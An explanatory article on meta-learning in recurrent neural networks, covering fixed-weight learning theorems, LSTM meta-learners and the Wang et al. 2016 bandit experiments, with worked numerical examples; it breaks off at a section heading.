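# Meta-learning in recurrent networks: is the learned procedure in the activations or the weights?

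## Background: how a network with fixed weights can still learn

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", means training a system on many related tasks so that it learns each new task faster than the ones before. Machine learning systems normally improve because a training procedure changes their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of a network acts on another. Recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their own activity back into themselves, can also improve while their weights stay fixed. After enough training on related tasks, such a network can start a new task by guessing and become competent at it, even if an experimenter has fixed its weights beforehand.

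Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. An ordinary algorithm trains the network, and the trained network's activity then carries out a second algorithm, which can be very different from the first. The second algorithm is partly in the activity and partly in the weights, as a network small enough to work out by hand shows.

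### Weights and state

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a number, its activation. In the plainest networks the output depends on the present input alone. A recurrent network also receives its own activations from the previous time step, so earlier events can affect what it does now. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a network as two functions:

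s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1})

y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1})

Here x_t is the input at time t, which might include a picture, the network's last action and the reward that followed. The output y_t might be a set of probabilities for the next action. The state s_t is the list of activations that the network carries over to the next step. Both functions use the same weights, w, at every step.

After two steps, the state is s_2 = g_w(x_2, g_w(x_1, s_0)), which depends on both inputs. After a hundred steps, it can depend on all hundred. With w and the starting state s_0 fixed, the same sequence of inputs always produces the same states and outputs. Mikulik and colleagues call this a state machine and note that one can read it as an online learning algorithm, meaning a procedure that takes in data one piece at a time and adjusts its behaviour as it goes.

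### The outer loop and the inner loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can, without being told which actions are correct. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps the data collected so far to a policy. This definition doesn't mention weights, so it covers both a program that rewrites its weights after every game and a recurrent network with fixed weights that turns its history into a state and uses that state to choose its next action. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that a policy that depends on the whole history works as a reinforcement learning algorithm, because both take in the history and return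 an action.

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, separate an inner level, which concerns a single task, from an outer level, which concerns many. For a recurrent network the outer loop runs roughly as follows. The training program draws a task at random from a collection of tasks, the task distribution. It sets the network's state to its starting value and lets the network act for a while, telling it at each step what it just did and what reward it got. Then it nudges the weights in the direction that would have earned more reward, draws another task, and starts again, usually many thousands of times. In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights w that maximise

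E_task [ E ( r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T ) ],

the expected total reward over T steps, averaged over tasks. (Many versions also discount later rewards.) The inner loop is whatever improvement takes place within those T steps.

This set-up pushes the network towards using its state, because the same weights have to serve every task and the network isn't told which task it is in. Beck and colleagues use this lack of a task description to distinguish meta-reinforcement learning from multi-task learning, where the agent receives one. If two tasks look alike at the start but call for different actions, the network can distinguish them only by their history, which reaches later steps only through the state. Weights that make the state carry information about the task therefore earn more reward, and the outer loop favours them. The designer has to supply a memory, a suitable range of tasks and the right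 inputs, but doesn't have to write an inner learning rule.

### A single unit that keeps a running average

Take a network with one unit, watching a slot machine that pays out either 1 or 0. Call the unit's activation h and let it follow

h_t = (1 − a)·h_{t-1} + a·r_t,

where r_t is the latest payout and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Start h at 0 and let the machine pay 1, then 1, then 0.

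| Step | Payout | h if a = 0.5 | h if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.171 |

The same equation can be rearranged as h_t = h_{t-1} + a·(r_t − h_{t-1}). At each step, h moves a fraction a of the way towards the latest payout. Psychologists know this as the Rescorla–Wagner rule and call a the learning rate. An output function could turn h into a decision, for instance by playing the machine whenever h is above the price of a play. At a price of 0.3, the unit with a = 0.5 would play after these three payouts and the unit with a = 0.1 would not.

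The fixed number a is the learning rule, and h is what the unit has learned. Swapping them separately shows the difference. A fresh unit with the same a, given h = 0.75, continues exactly as if it had received the two payouts itself. Two units with h = 0.75 have the same estimate of the machine's payout, but if their values of a differ, they update that estimate differently. After a payout of 0, the unit with a = 0.5 drops to 0.375, and the one with a = 0.1 drops only to 0.675.

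The outer loop has to find a good value of a, which depends on the machines. If a machine pays out half the time forever, the running average never settles completely. Its long-run variance is a/(2 − a) times the variance of a single payout, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29 for a = 0.5 and 0.11 for a = 0.1. The smaller learning rate is therefore more accurate in the long run on steady machines. But if the payout rate suddenly changes, the expected gap between h and the new rate shrinks by a factor of 1 − a per step. The unit with a = 0.5 halves the gap in one step, while the unit with a = 0.1 needs seven. Training on machines whose payout rates change would therefore favour a larger a than training on steady ones, and the unit's one weight would reflect this difference in its training tasks. The starting value can also reflect the training tasks. Starting at 0 amounts to assuming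 that the machine never pays, and with a = 0.1 the estimate is still only 0.19 after two payouts out of two.

Wang and colleagues call tuning one number like this meta-learning in the narrow sense, which is the sense earlier neuroscience had mostly discussed. Their own claim is broader, because in a larger network the outer loop shapes the whole function g_w. For example, a second variable n could count the payouts seen so far, and h could move by 1/n of the gap instead of a fixed fraction. With the same three payouts, h now goes 1, 1, 0.67, which is the plain average. The learning rate has gone from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 without any change in the weights, because the current rate is now part of the state and only the rule for computing it is fixed. Something like this happens in trained networks. Wang and colleagues found that their network's effective learning rate was higher in tasks where payouts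 changed quickly, even though the weights were frozen throughout.

Together, h and n also hold everything worth knowing about a machine of this kind. Multiplying them gives the number of wins, and subtracting the wins from n gives the number of losses. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among several such machines with unrelated payout rates. Mikulik and colleagues point out that the best possible agent needs to remember only the wins and losses on each machine.

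*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of monkeys, rats and mice in simple reward tasks. Networks of one to four units predicted the animals' choices more accurately than over thirty standard models from psychology and neuroscience. These networks were trained to imitate animals, not to earn reward, so they are not meta-learners, but their activations and weights have the same roles as in a meta-learner. Ji-An and colleagues distinguish dynamical variables, which change over time and represent current beliefs, from parameters, which stay fixed and specify how the variables change. Their networks of one or two units have roughly 40 to 80 parameters, so even at this scale the rule takes far more numbers to write down than the current beliefs do.

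### Three questions in place of one

"Is the learned procedure in the activations or the weights?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Where does the network store the rule by which it learns?
- Where does it hold what it has found out about the present task?
- What changes while its performance improves?

In the running average, the rule is in the weight a, the knowledge is in the activation h, and only h changes. Much of the confusion comes from the word "dynamics". Wang and colleagues write, about earlier work on recurrent networks, that the process of learning within a task "inheres entirely in the dynamics of the recurrent network". This is true, but the dynamics include both the function g_w, which the weights determine, and the sequence of states it produces, and a procedure needs both.

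Suppose that every machine in training paid out either 90% or 10% of the time. A trained network's state then only needs to distinguish good machines from bad ones, because the weights can store the two payout rates and how to respond to each. The state still changes and performance still improves, but most of the information the network uses about the current machine was already in the weights before the first payout. Whether to call this process learning depends largely on how much of the information is new and how much the state merely selects from what the weights already store. The terms "weights" and "state" are also harder to separate in fast-weight networks, whose state is a set of connection strengths. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) uses "meta variables" and "learned variables" to avoid this confusion.

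Other methods of meta-learning do change the weights on each new task. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), the outer loop searches for good starting weights, and the inner loop updates them with a gradient step computed from the new task's data. A recurrent meta-learner instead keeps its knowledge of the task in what Beck and colleagues call "ephemeral hidden states".

### Interventions that can tell them apart

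To answer any of these questions, experimenters have to interfere with one part of the network and see what it can still do, because watching it improve shows only its behaviour.

The most basic intervention is to freeze the weights. Wang and colleagues did this by setting the learning rate of the outer loop to zero before testing on new tasks. If performance still improves within a task, weight changes are not the cause. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) applies this reasoning to transformers, networks that receive a stretch of past inputs all at once. With the parameters fixed, any adjustment must come from the forward pass, the computation that turns inputs into outputs. Freezing does not reveal what kind of computation this is. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memory of the training tasks cannot explain improvement on test tasks that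 differ drastically from them, so the network must be running some reinforcement learning process. That seems right when the test tasks are so different. But Moeini and colleagues report that the early recurrent networks did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. One hypothesis they mention is that these networks work out which familiar task the new one most resembles and then act as if they were in it, like the network that only needs "good one" or "bad one". A network with frozen weights would improve whether it did this or ran a reinforcement learning process.

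With the weights frozen, setting h back to 0 in the middle of a task makes the unit identical to one that has never seen the machine. The same is true of any recurrent network with frozen weights and no other memory, and it follows from the two equations without an experiment. Wang and colleagues reset the state at the start of every task, so it carries nothing over from the previous one. A reset doesn't show what form the lost knowledge took, because it erases a tally of wins and losses just as thoroughly as raw memories.

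Another approach is to withhold the reward from the input. Reward affects a meta-learning network in two ways. The outer loop uses it to adjust the weights, and the network receives it as an input at each step. Wang and colleagues removed only the input, and performance on all their bandit tasks fell to chance. The inner loop therefore depends on information about reward, and practice or the passing of time alone does not explain the improvement. The result leaves open where that information goes inside the network. The method of withholding reward also matters. If the input is a constant 0, the running average will count every 0 as a losing play, so it is still receiving information.

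Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, switched off 30% of the units in a trained network just before some of its choices, and those choices depended less on past rewards. They did something comparable in mice, in a region at the front of the brain, with a similar effect. So the activity matters at the moment of choice. It is harder to tell whether that activity stores past rewards or computes with them, because, as *Differentiable plasticity* (2018) notes, fixed-weight recurrent networks have to use the same neurons for both storage and computation. In the mice, the use of reward history largely recovered on the following trials, which suggests that the record of past rewards survived, perhaps in other regions or in a form that silencing did not affect.

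The closest one can come to freezing all the weights of a living brain is to block synaptic plasticity, the lasting changes in connection strength between neurons. Hattori and colleagues used a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that many of these changes require. Blocking CaMKII during training slowed the mice's improvement over the weeks, but blocking it in mice that already knew the task made no detectable difference to their trial-by-trial choices. We would expect this if slow learning used plasticity and fast learning used activity. The evidence is weaker than that from a frozen network, though, because the inhibitor acted in only one region and on one family of mechanisms, and Hattori and colleagues say they cannot exclude a contribution from other forms of plasticity.

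Without an intervention of this sort, researchers can only infer where learning occurs. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of four rats as the animals discovered that feeding sites ran dry and refilled. Patterns of activity across the neurons changed over days as the rats took the rule into account. The recordings show this change, but it could have come from altered connections among the recorded neurons or from altered signals from elsewhere. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports fast and slow adjustment in people. It says that the fast kind presumably occurs in activations and the slow kind in weights, but that the study could not determine where either occurs.

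## Fixed-weight learning from 1990 to 2001: a theorem, hand-built networks and a trained LSTM

Behaviour alone cannot settle where learning occurs, and a theorem from 1990 explains why. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate the learning algorithm of a network whose weights do. The theorem covered most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use. Cotter and Conwell concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its synaptic weights. They demonstrated this by converting a backpropagation network into one with fixed weights. (Backpropagation is the standard way of training neural networks. It traces an error at the output back through the network to find how each weight should change.)

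Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, state the theorem that for any network that learns by changing its weights, together with its learning algorithm, there is a fixed-weight network that can learn every mapping the original can learn. The fixed-weight network has to be recurrent, even if the original was not.

### Turning a weight into an activation

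The construction works because a learning algorithm is itself a function. An ordinary network computes its output from the input and the weights, y = F(x, W). Its learning algorithm computes new weights from the old weights, the input and the correct answer, or target, d:

W_new = U(W, x, d).

F and U have the same form as the two functions that define a recurrent network. If the state is W, then U corresponds to g and F corresponds to f. By universal approximation, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. So a network with fixed weights can approximate both F and U, and feeding the output of U back in at the next step makes it recurrent. The old weights W are now activations in the new network, whose own weights encode how to use W and how to update it.

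Take a network with a single weight w and output w·x, which learns by error correction with a rate of 0.25:

w_new = w + 0.25·(d − w·x)·x

Start at w = 0 and give it two examples of a function that doubles its input.

| Example | Output w·x | Error | Change in w | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, d = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 2, d = 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A third example, x = 3 and d = 6, would give an error of 0 and leave w at 2.

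Nothing in this arithmetic requires w to be a connection strength. A unit can hold the same number as its activation h, with a connection of strength 1 back to itself so that the value persists:

h_t = h_{t-1} + 0.25·(d_t − h_{t-1}·x_t)·x_t

Given the same examples, h goes from 0 to 0.5 to 2.0. The rate of 0.25 and the connections that compute the correction are now the fixed weights. If x is always 1, the formula reduces to the running average from the previous section, with a = 0.25.

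An ordinary unit multiplies each incoming signal by a fixed number, so when w was a connection strength, the connection computed w·x. Once w has become an activation, h, and x varies, the network has to multiply two signals, h and x. It then has to multiply the error by x, which is also a product of two signals.

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, sketch the conversion starting from a connection and its update rule. They replace the rule with a recurrent network that keeps the old weight circulating as a signal, and replace the connection with a unit that multiplies its inputs. If necessary, they then replace the multiplying unit with a small network of ordinary units. The sketch leaves out timing. In practice, a network that has to answer before it receives the target gets the target one step late, so it must also store the previous x to pair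 it with the target.

In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, Cotter and Conwell (1991) concluded that understanding a network in a brain may require determining the values of fixed parameters scattered throughout it. In the example, a recording of h would show the number 2.0 but not directly show the rate of 0.25. They also used the conversion to illustrate why a network can approximate any function even if its only adjustable weights are the thresholds of its hidden units. A threshold is a constant added to a unit's input. A stored activation that reaches the unit through a fixed connection adds to its input in the same way, so it can serve as an adjustable threshold.

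### Networks with backpropagation built in

Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, presented four networks of this kind. All were "high-order" networks, meaning that some of their units multiply signals together. Two had standard backpropagation embedded in their fixed weights. The other two used a more efficient rule, which the researchers discovered by examining variations in the wiring. This rule was also based on gradient descent (repeated small changes in whichever direction reduces the error). All four networks could learn both Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false, and continuous ones. Each network learned continually as part of its ordinary operation, with no separate program to switch the learning on and off.

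The researchers also disturbed the weights to test how precise they had to be. Most could vary considerably without much harm, but the recurrent connections that stored information had to be accurate to within 0.5%. If such a connection is slightly too weak, the stored value leaks away. For example, if the unit that holds h connects to itself with strength 0.995 instead of 1, and nothing corrects it, it loses half its value in about 138 steps. At 0.95, it loses half in about 14 steps. New examples partly make up for the leak because each one pushes h back towards the right value.

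These networks are bigger than the ones they imitate. Younger and Redd, who later tested fixed-weight networks on optical hardware, report that a network of ordinary units used 13 neurons and 30 connections just to multiply two signals, with a mean squared error of 0.0013. One of their complete learners had 29 neurons and 100 fixed connections, and it could learn any function that a single connection feeding one neuron can compute with a weight between −4 and 4. It took 13 steps on average to learn a new function, which Younger and Redd call very comparable to ordinary backpropagation that updates after each example. Its mean squared error afterwards was 0.0083.

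Multiplication needed a much smaller circuit when each signal was encoded as a random train of pulses, with more pulses for higher values. Two independent signals then pulse at the same moment with a probability equal to the product of their values, so signals of 0.5 and 0.4 coincide 20% of the time. Multiplying signals this way took only two neurons and five connections. With this encoding, Younger and Redd built a network of 33 neurons and 56 connections that could learn any of the 14 Boolean functions of two inputs that a single neuron can represent. The version with ordinary signals had over 300 connections.

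They had a practical reason to accept the extra size. In their hardware, the weights were grey patches that dimmed a beam of light. Light crosses such a patch almost instantly, but changing the patch takes milliseconds. Holding the learned values in the light signals avoided the slow step, and the weights could even be on 35 mm film, which nobody can adjust once it has been developed. (On the test bench, software still did the adding and the other non-optical steps.)

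The resources the 1999 networks needed grew roughly in proportion to their number of connections. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* replaces every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network whose state holds the weight's current value. All the tiny networks share one set of fixed parameters, which reduces the storage needed for the learning rule. After training to imitate backpropagation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the system could learn to classify both digits and pictures of clothing purely by running forward. In a related experiment that did not start from a given algorithm, about 2,400 fixed parameters governed about 257,200 changing values. A standard recurrent network has the opposite proportions, because N units have only about N activations but up to N² connections. With so many weights, training can easily produce ones that contain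 solutions to particular tasks.

### Gradient descent finds the rule

A person chose the learning algorithm in all the hand-built networks, but in 2001 Younger and colleagues used training to find one. They reasoned that any recurrent network is already a learning machine of some sort, though a very inefficient one if its weights are random. The network's error changes smoothly as its weights change, so gradient descent can improve whatever learning algorithm they encode. The training method can be a standard one, but the training set has to contain sequences of examples from many functions instead of many examples of one function.

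Their first set of functions was the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. A training pass went through 100 functions drawn from this set in random order, with 256 random examples of each, for a total of 25,600. At each step the network received three numbers: the two current inputs and the target from the previous step. The supervisory program used the current target to measure the error, but the network didn't receive that target until one step later. This delay prevents the network from copying the answer. It also requires the network to combine the late target with its own memory of the previous inputs, since a target of 1 helps identify the function only when paired with the inputs that produced it.

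The researchers tried several recurrent architectures, each with its own version of backpropagation. The only fully successful one was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network. An LSTM contains memory cells, each built around a linear unit that feeds back to itself. An input gate multiplies whatever is trying to enter the cell, and an output gate multiplies what leaves it, so a gate value near 0 blocks a signal and a value near 1 lets it through. Other units in the network learn when to open the gates. Younger and colleagues included the LSTM because Yashwant Shitoot had noticed how much it resembled the earlier fixed-weight networks. It learned to learn all three sets of functions they tried:

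| Functions | Hidden units | Examples per function | Training passes | Mean squared error on test data | Steps to learn a function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 6 memory cells, 6 ordinary units | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 10 |
| Single-neuron functions | 6 memory cells, 6 ordinary units | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Single-neuron functions | 6 memory cells, 6 ordinary units | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
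| Quadratic | 12 memory cells, 6 ordinary units, then a layer of 40 | 100 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

The single-neuron functions are those that one neuron with two inputs and a bias can compute exactly, with all three parameters between −1 and 1. The quadratic functions have the form

y = a·x_1² + b·x_2² + c·x_1·x_2 + d·x_1 + e·x_2 + f,

with coefficients between −1 and 1 and the output rescaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The abstract of the paper gives 30 examples for learning a new quadratic, while the table of results gives 35 steps on average. The error of 0.00068 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.026, or 4% of the output range. There are no comparable figures in the paper for the architectures that failed, and it does not list them by name, so one can't tell from it how close they came.

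These inner-loop speeds are reasonable but not exceptional. Six suitable examples determine a quadratic of this kind exactly if the learner already knows that it is a quadratic. The LSTM's only prior information was what training had put into its weights. The outer loop was much slower. For the Boolean set, 800 passes used about 20 million examples to produce a network that needs ten examples to learn a function.

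The three sets differ in how strongly they show learning rather than recognition. With 100 random draws from sixteen Boolean functions, each training pass almost certainly contained all sixteen, so a network could succeed by recognizing which function it was seeing. The trained network apparently did this, since its memory cells held a different four-digit binary code for each function. The other sets are continuous, so a test function would practically never match one from training. In the network for single-neuron functions, the memory cells held three continuous values, and those functions have three parameters. The quadratic network also stored continuous values, along with a signal roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps taken. Younger and colleagues believe that the network used this signal to give early errors more influence. If so, training had found something like the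 running average whose rate falls as 1/n.

They gave two reasons for the LSTM's success. Long-term storage needs a linear unit with a self-connection weight very close to 1, and the input gates let the network protect what it has stored. The same requirement on the self-connection produced the 0.5% tolerance in 1999. The gates also multiply one signal by another. So gradient descent found the learning algorithm, but it started from an architecture that already contained the parts that had been hardest to build.

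### Learning that outlasts the teacher

All these networks receive the correct answers as input for as long as they run. Taking the answers away can be harmful, because the learning rule keeps running without them. Suppose the unit in the worked example has reached h = 2, and someone then stops supplying the answers and leaves that input at 0. At the next x = 1, the rule treats the 0 as the correct answer and lowers h to 1.5.

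In *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019), Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues designed networks of 500 to 3,000 units that could learn to produce a signal that changes over time, such as an oscillation, and then continue producing it without a teacher. Pretraining adjusted only the output weights, some of which also affected the rest of the network because the outputs fed back into it. One output produced the signal, and a second produced a "context", a number that pretraining tied to the required signal. With all weights then fixed, the network received the difference between its output and a new target signal, and adapted within a few of the signal's characteristic times. When the researchers removed this error input and held the context at its recent average, the network went on producing the signal.

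After pretraining on sine waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20, the networks could learn periods in between and slightly outside that range. Networks of 3,000 units also learned more complicated repeating signals, made of ten harmonics, with a median success rate close to 90%. Much of this could be seen as interpolation, since the new signals came from the same family as the old ones and the context varied smoothly across that family. A test with pendulums of different masses is harder to explain that way. The networks learned an unfamiliar pendulum while a random force drove it, then correctly produced its response to a triangular wave of force, a response they had not seen for that pendulum.

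The context also slightly blurs the distinction between weights and state. During learning it is an activation that carries what the network has learned about the task, but the experimenters hold it constant during testing, so it then works like another fixed parameter.

### What the theorem leaves open

Younger and Redd describe the 1991 version of the theorem as an existence proof, which did not specify how to generate the fixed-weight network. The existence result itself also raises a difficulty, because a network that approximates a learning algorithm feeds its slightly wrong state back into itself at every step. Small errors can accumulate until the network no longer behaves like the algorithm.

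Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen (2007), in *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks*, dealt with this problem for one case. Their network must identify which of several known kinds of signal it is receiving and estimate an unknown parameter of that signal. For each kind, the system runs an internal copy of the signal with a guessed parameter. The guess sweeps back and forth across the possible range at a speed proportional to the mismatch between the copy and the real signal, so it stops when the two agree. But small disturbances could drastically change this system's long-run behaviour, and Tyukin and colleagues thought that a neural approximation of it would probably fail. They therefore added a small constant to the speed, so that the guess never quite stops. It stays near the right value for as long as the designer chooses, then moves away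 and returns. They proved that a fixed-weight recurrent network can follow this more robust system indefinitely, provided that the noise is small and that different parameter values make a noticeable difference to the signal within a fixed time.

Later universality results for recurrent networks are broader but less informative about learning. Some fixed recurrent networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the input describes the function. The construction divides the region into a grid. The input is a query followed by a list of each cell's position and the function's value at its centre. The network keeps the query in its state, compares it with each entry and picks out the value for the matching cell. With three input variables and ten divisions of each, the list has 1,000 entries.

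This is a lookup table. The network infers nothing about a cell that is missing from the list, whereas the unit with h = 2 gives the right answer for new inputs. The construction also needs very exact weights, which gradient descent is unlikely to produce. In a version that looks up strings of symbols, rounding errors alone can make most of the output wrong, though gates that multiply signals make it much more robust. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes further in separating universality from training because, as its title indicates, it is about approximating functions through the input to transformers with random weights. If a network can be universal before any training, its universality can't be evidence that training has found a learning algorithm.

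Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* that training one architecture is guaranteed to produce a network that learns as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a short program can describe. The architecture reuses a small, fixed number of weights many times, which lets them encode such a program. Random starting weights have a fixed chance of encoding it, so the method restarts repeatedly and keeps the version that does best on held-out data. This resembles guessing programs and testing them more than gradual improvement by gradient descent. Goel and colleagues say that the constants in their analysis are too large to be directly meaningful in practice.

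Experiments show that the existence of suitable weights is a poor guide to what training finds. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on linear regression. Each network saw 12 examples of an unknown linear function from three numbers to three numbers, then predicted the output for a new input. In a simplified network with multiplying gates, the state adds up the products of inputs and outputs, and the network multiplies this total by the new input. That amounts to one step of gradient descent starting from zero. The trained network had a loss of 0.0945, against 0.0947 for the best possible single step, and an analysis of its weights confirmed that it computed virtually the same function.

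A single LSTM layer can in principle also carry out linear self-attention, the more general operation that includes this gradient step. When Zucchet and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate that operation, gradient descent did not find the solution. The GRU, a related architecture, cannot carry out the operation, but it did best on regression among the architectures they compared. With enough parameters, these nonlinear networks beat the single gradient step, presumably by some other method. Even for the simplified network, training needed about twice as many units as the solution uses.

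*Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024) adds another construction, in which each additional layer performs one more step of gradient descent. This construction again relies on multiplying signals at the output.

For one narrow case there is a proof that gradient descent itself gets there. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, analysed a simplified layer of Mamba, a modern recurrent architecture. From random starting weights, training leads it to update its state, as read through its output weights, by

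h_t = α·h_{t-1} + (1 − α)·β·y_t·x_t,

where x_t is a list of d numbers, y_t is the output of an unknown linear function, and α and β are constants. Its expected loss after N examples is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N). With five input numbers and 100 examples this is 0.45, compared with 2.5 for always guessing zero. Five noise-free examples would be enough to solve the problem exactly.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent. It is simpler than the error correction in the worked example, because the update only keeps a running average of the products y·x and never compares the network's prediction with the target. The proof depends on choices that training doesn't make. The state has to be large, at least on the order of d² numbers, and the researchers fixed the rate of forgetting in advance, so that the first of the N examples counts about half as much as the last. Training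 determined what the network writes into its state and how it reads the state out.

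## Bandits, the two-step task and Harlow's task: the experiments of Wang et al. 2016

The fixed-weight networks of the 1990s and the LSTM of 2001 received the correct answers as part of their input. A reinforcement learning agent gets less information. If it plays one of two slot machines, it learns something about that machine from the payout but usually nothing about the other, so it has to decide when to try the other one. A network with fixed weights therefore needs a way to explore as well as a way to update its estimates.

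Wang and colleagues ran six experiments to test whether training could produce such a network, and reinterpreted a seventh from earlier work on navigation. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) reported closely related experiments in *RL²* at about the same time.

### Training and testing the network

In the bandit and two-step experiments, the network was an LSTM with 48 units. At each step it received its last action, the reward that followed and the current step number. It produced probabilities for the next action and an estimate, V, of the rewards still to come. Each task lasted one episode of a fixed number of steps. The network's state returned to its starting value before each new episode, both in training and in the tests with frozen weights.

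In the outer loop, an algorithm called advantage actor-critic adjusted the weights. It compares the rewards the network received with the rewards it expected. For each step t, it adds up the rewards from then on:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The advantage is G_t − V_t, the amount by which the rewards exceeded the network's estimate. The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

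(G_t − V_t) · ∇ log π(a_t),

where π(a_t) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more probable when the network is next in a similar state, and one that turned out worse becomes less probable. Two further terms make V more accurate and encourage varied choices. In the bandit experiments, the encouragement of variety faded to nothing over the course of training.

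Because G_t includes later rewards, an action that earned no reward itself can still have a positive advantage if its result helped the network choose better afterwards. Training can therefore favour exploration without anyone programming an exploration rule for the inner loop.

The researchers measured performance in the bandit tasks mostly by regret, the expected reward that an agent loses by not always playing the best arm. In a bandit problem b, the regret after T trials is

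Regret_T(b) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ μ*(b) − μ_{a_t}(b) ],

where μ*(b) is the payout rate of the best arm and μ_{a_t}(b) is the rate of the arm chosen on trial t. If two arms pay out 75% and 25% of the time, every choice of the worse arm adds 0.5, and guessing for 100 trials costs 25 on average. The formula uses the true payout rates, so luck with individual payouts doesn't affect the score.

### Two independent arms

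In the first experiment, each of two arms had a payout rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. Training lasted for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each, and testing used 300 new episodes with the weights frozen. The better arm pays out two-thirds of the time on average, so choosing at random would earn about 17 fewer payouts per episode than always choosing the better arm.

The researchers compared the network with three established algorithms. Suppose an agent has won on 9 of 15 pulls of arm A and 2 of 5 pulls of arm B. Arm A looks better, but there is little evidence about B.

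**UCB** (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and plays the arm with the higher total. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives the total as the arm's average plus √(α·ln t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has played that arm and α is a constant. With α = 1, the totals on the 21st trial are 1.05 for A and 1.18 for B, so UCB plays B.

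**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate. The agent draws one random value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the largest value (Kaufmann, 2016, *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*). If the agent starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely, it would play B about 23% of the time in this example.

**Gittins indices** put a price on each arm. The index is the price per play at which it is only just worth starting on an arm, if the player can stop at any time. Take an arm that nobody has played, with two plays left and a price of λ. The first play gains 1/2 − λ on average. After a win, the expected payout rate rises to 2/3 and the player continues. After a loss, it falls to 1/3 and the player stops. The index is the λ that solves

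(1/2 − λ) + (1/2)·(2/3 − λ) = 0,

which is 5/9, or about 0.56. With only one play left, it would be 0.5. The difference is what the information from the first play is worth.

The trained network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and higher regret than Gittins indices. Lattimore points out that the Gittins strategy is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no strategy does better on average, in general only for endless games in which each later reward counts for a constant fraction of the one before. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call it Bayes-optimal for a game of fixed length. But Kaufmann simulated two-armed games of up to 70 trials, with payout rates drawn the same way, and the Gittins strategy came very close to the true optimum. The results therefore still roughly support the researchers' interpretation that the network had some room for improvement,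 though it did better than two good general-purpose methods.

The network's lead over UCB and Thompson sampling is less impressive than it sounds, because the network had trained on exactly the kind of problem in the test, whereas UCB's guarantees hold for any payout rates. The network also received the trial number, and every episode it had seen was 100 trials long, so it could learn to stop exploring near the end. Standard UCB and Thompson sampling don't account for when a game ends.

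The network adapted its exploration to the problem within an episode. In a follow-up that applies the same idea to the brain, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), a network settled on one arm more slowly when the payout rates were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.25 and 0.75.

Later work has produced similar rankings with other networks. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), a standard recurrent agent came close to the Bayes-optimal score on two-armed bandits. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a transformer trained only to collect reward outperformed both Thompson sampling and the ε-greedy method on three-armed bandits. The ε-greedy method plays the arm that looks best except for a small share of random choices. The transformer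 kept exploring even when the researchers set the discount factor between episodes to zero, which removed the credit for rewards in later episodes. That credit may therefore not fully explain why such agents explore.

### Linked arms

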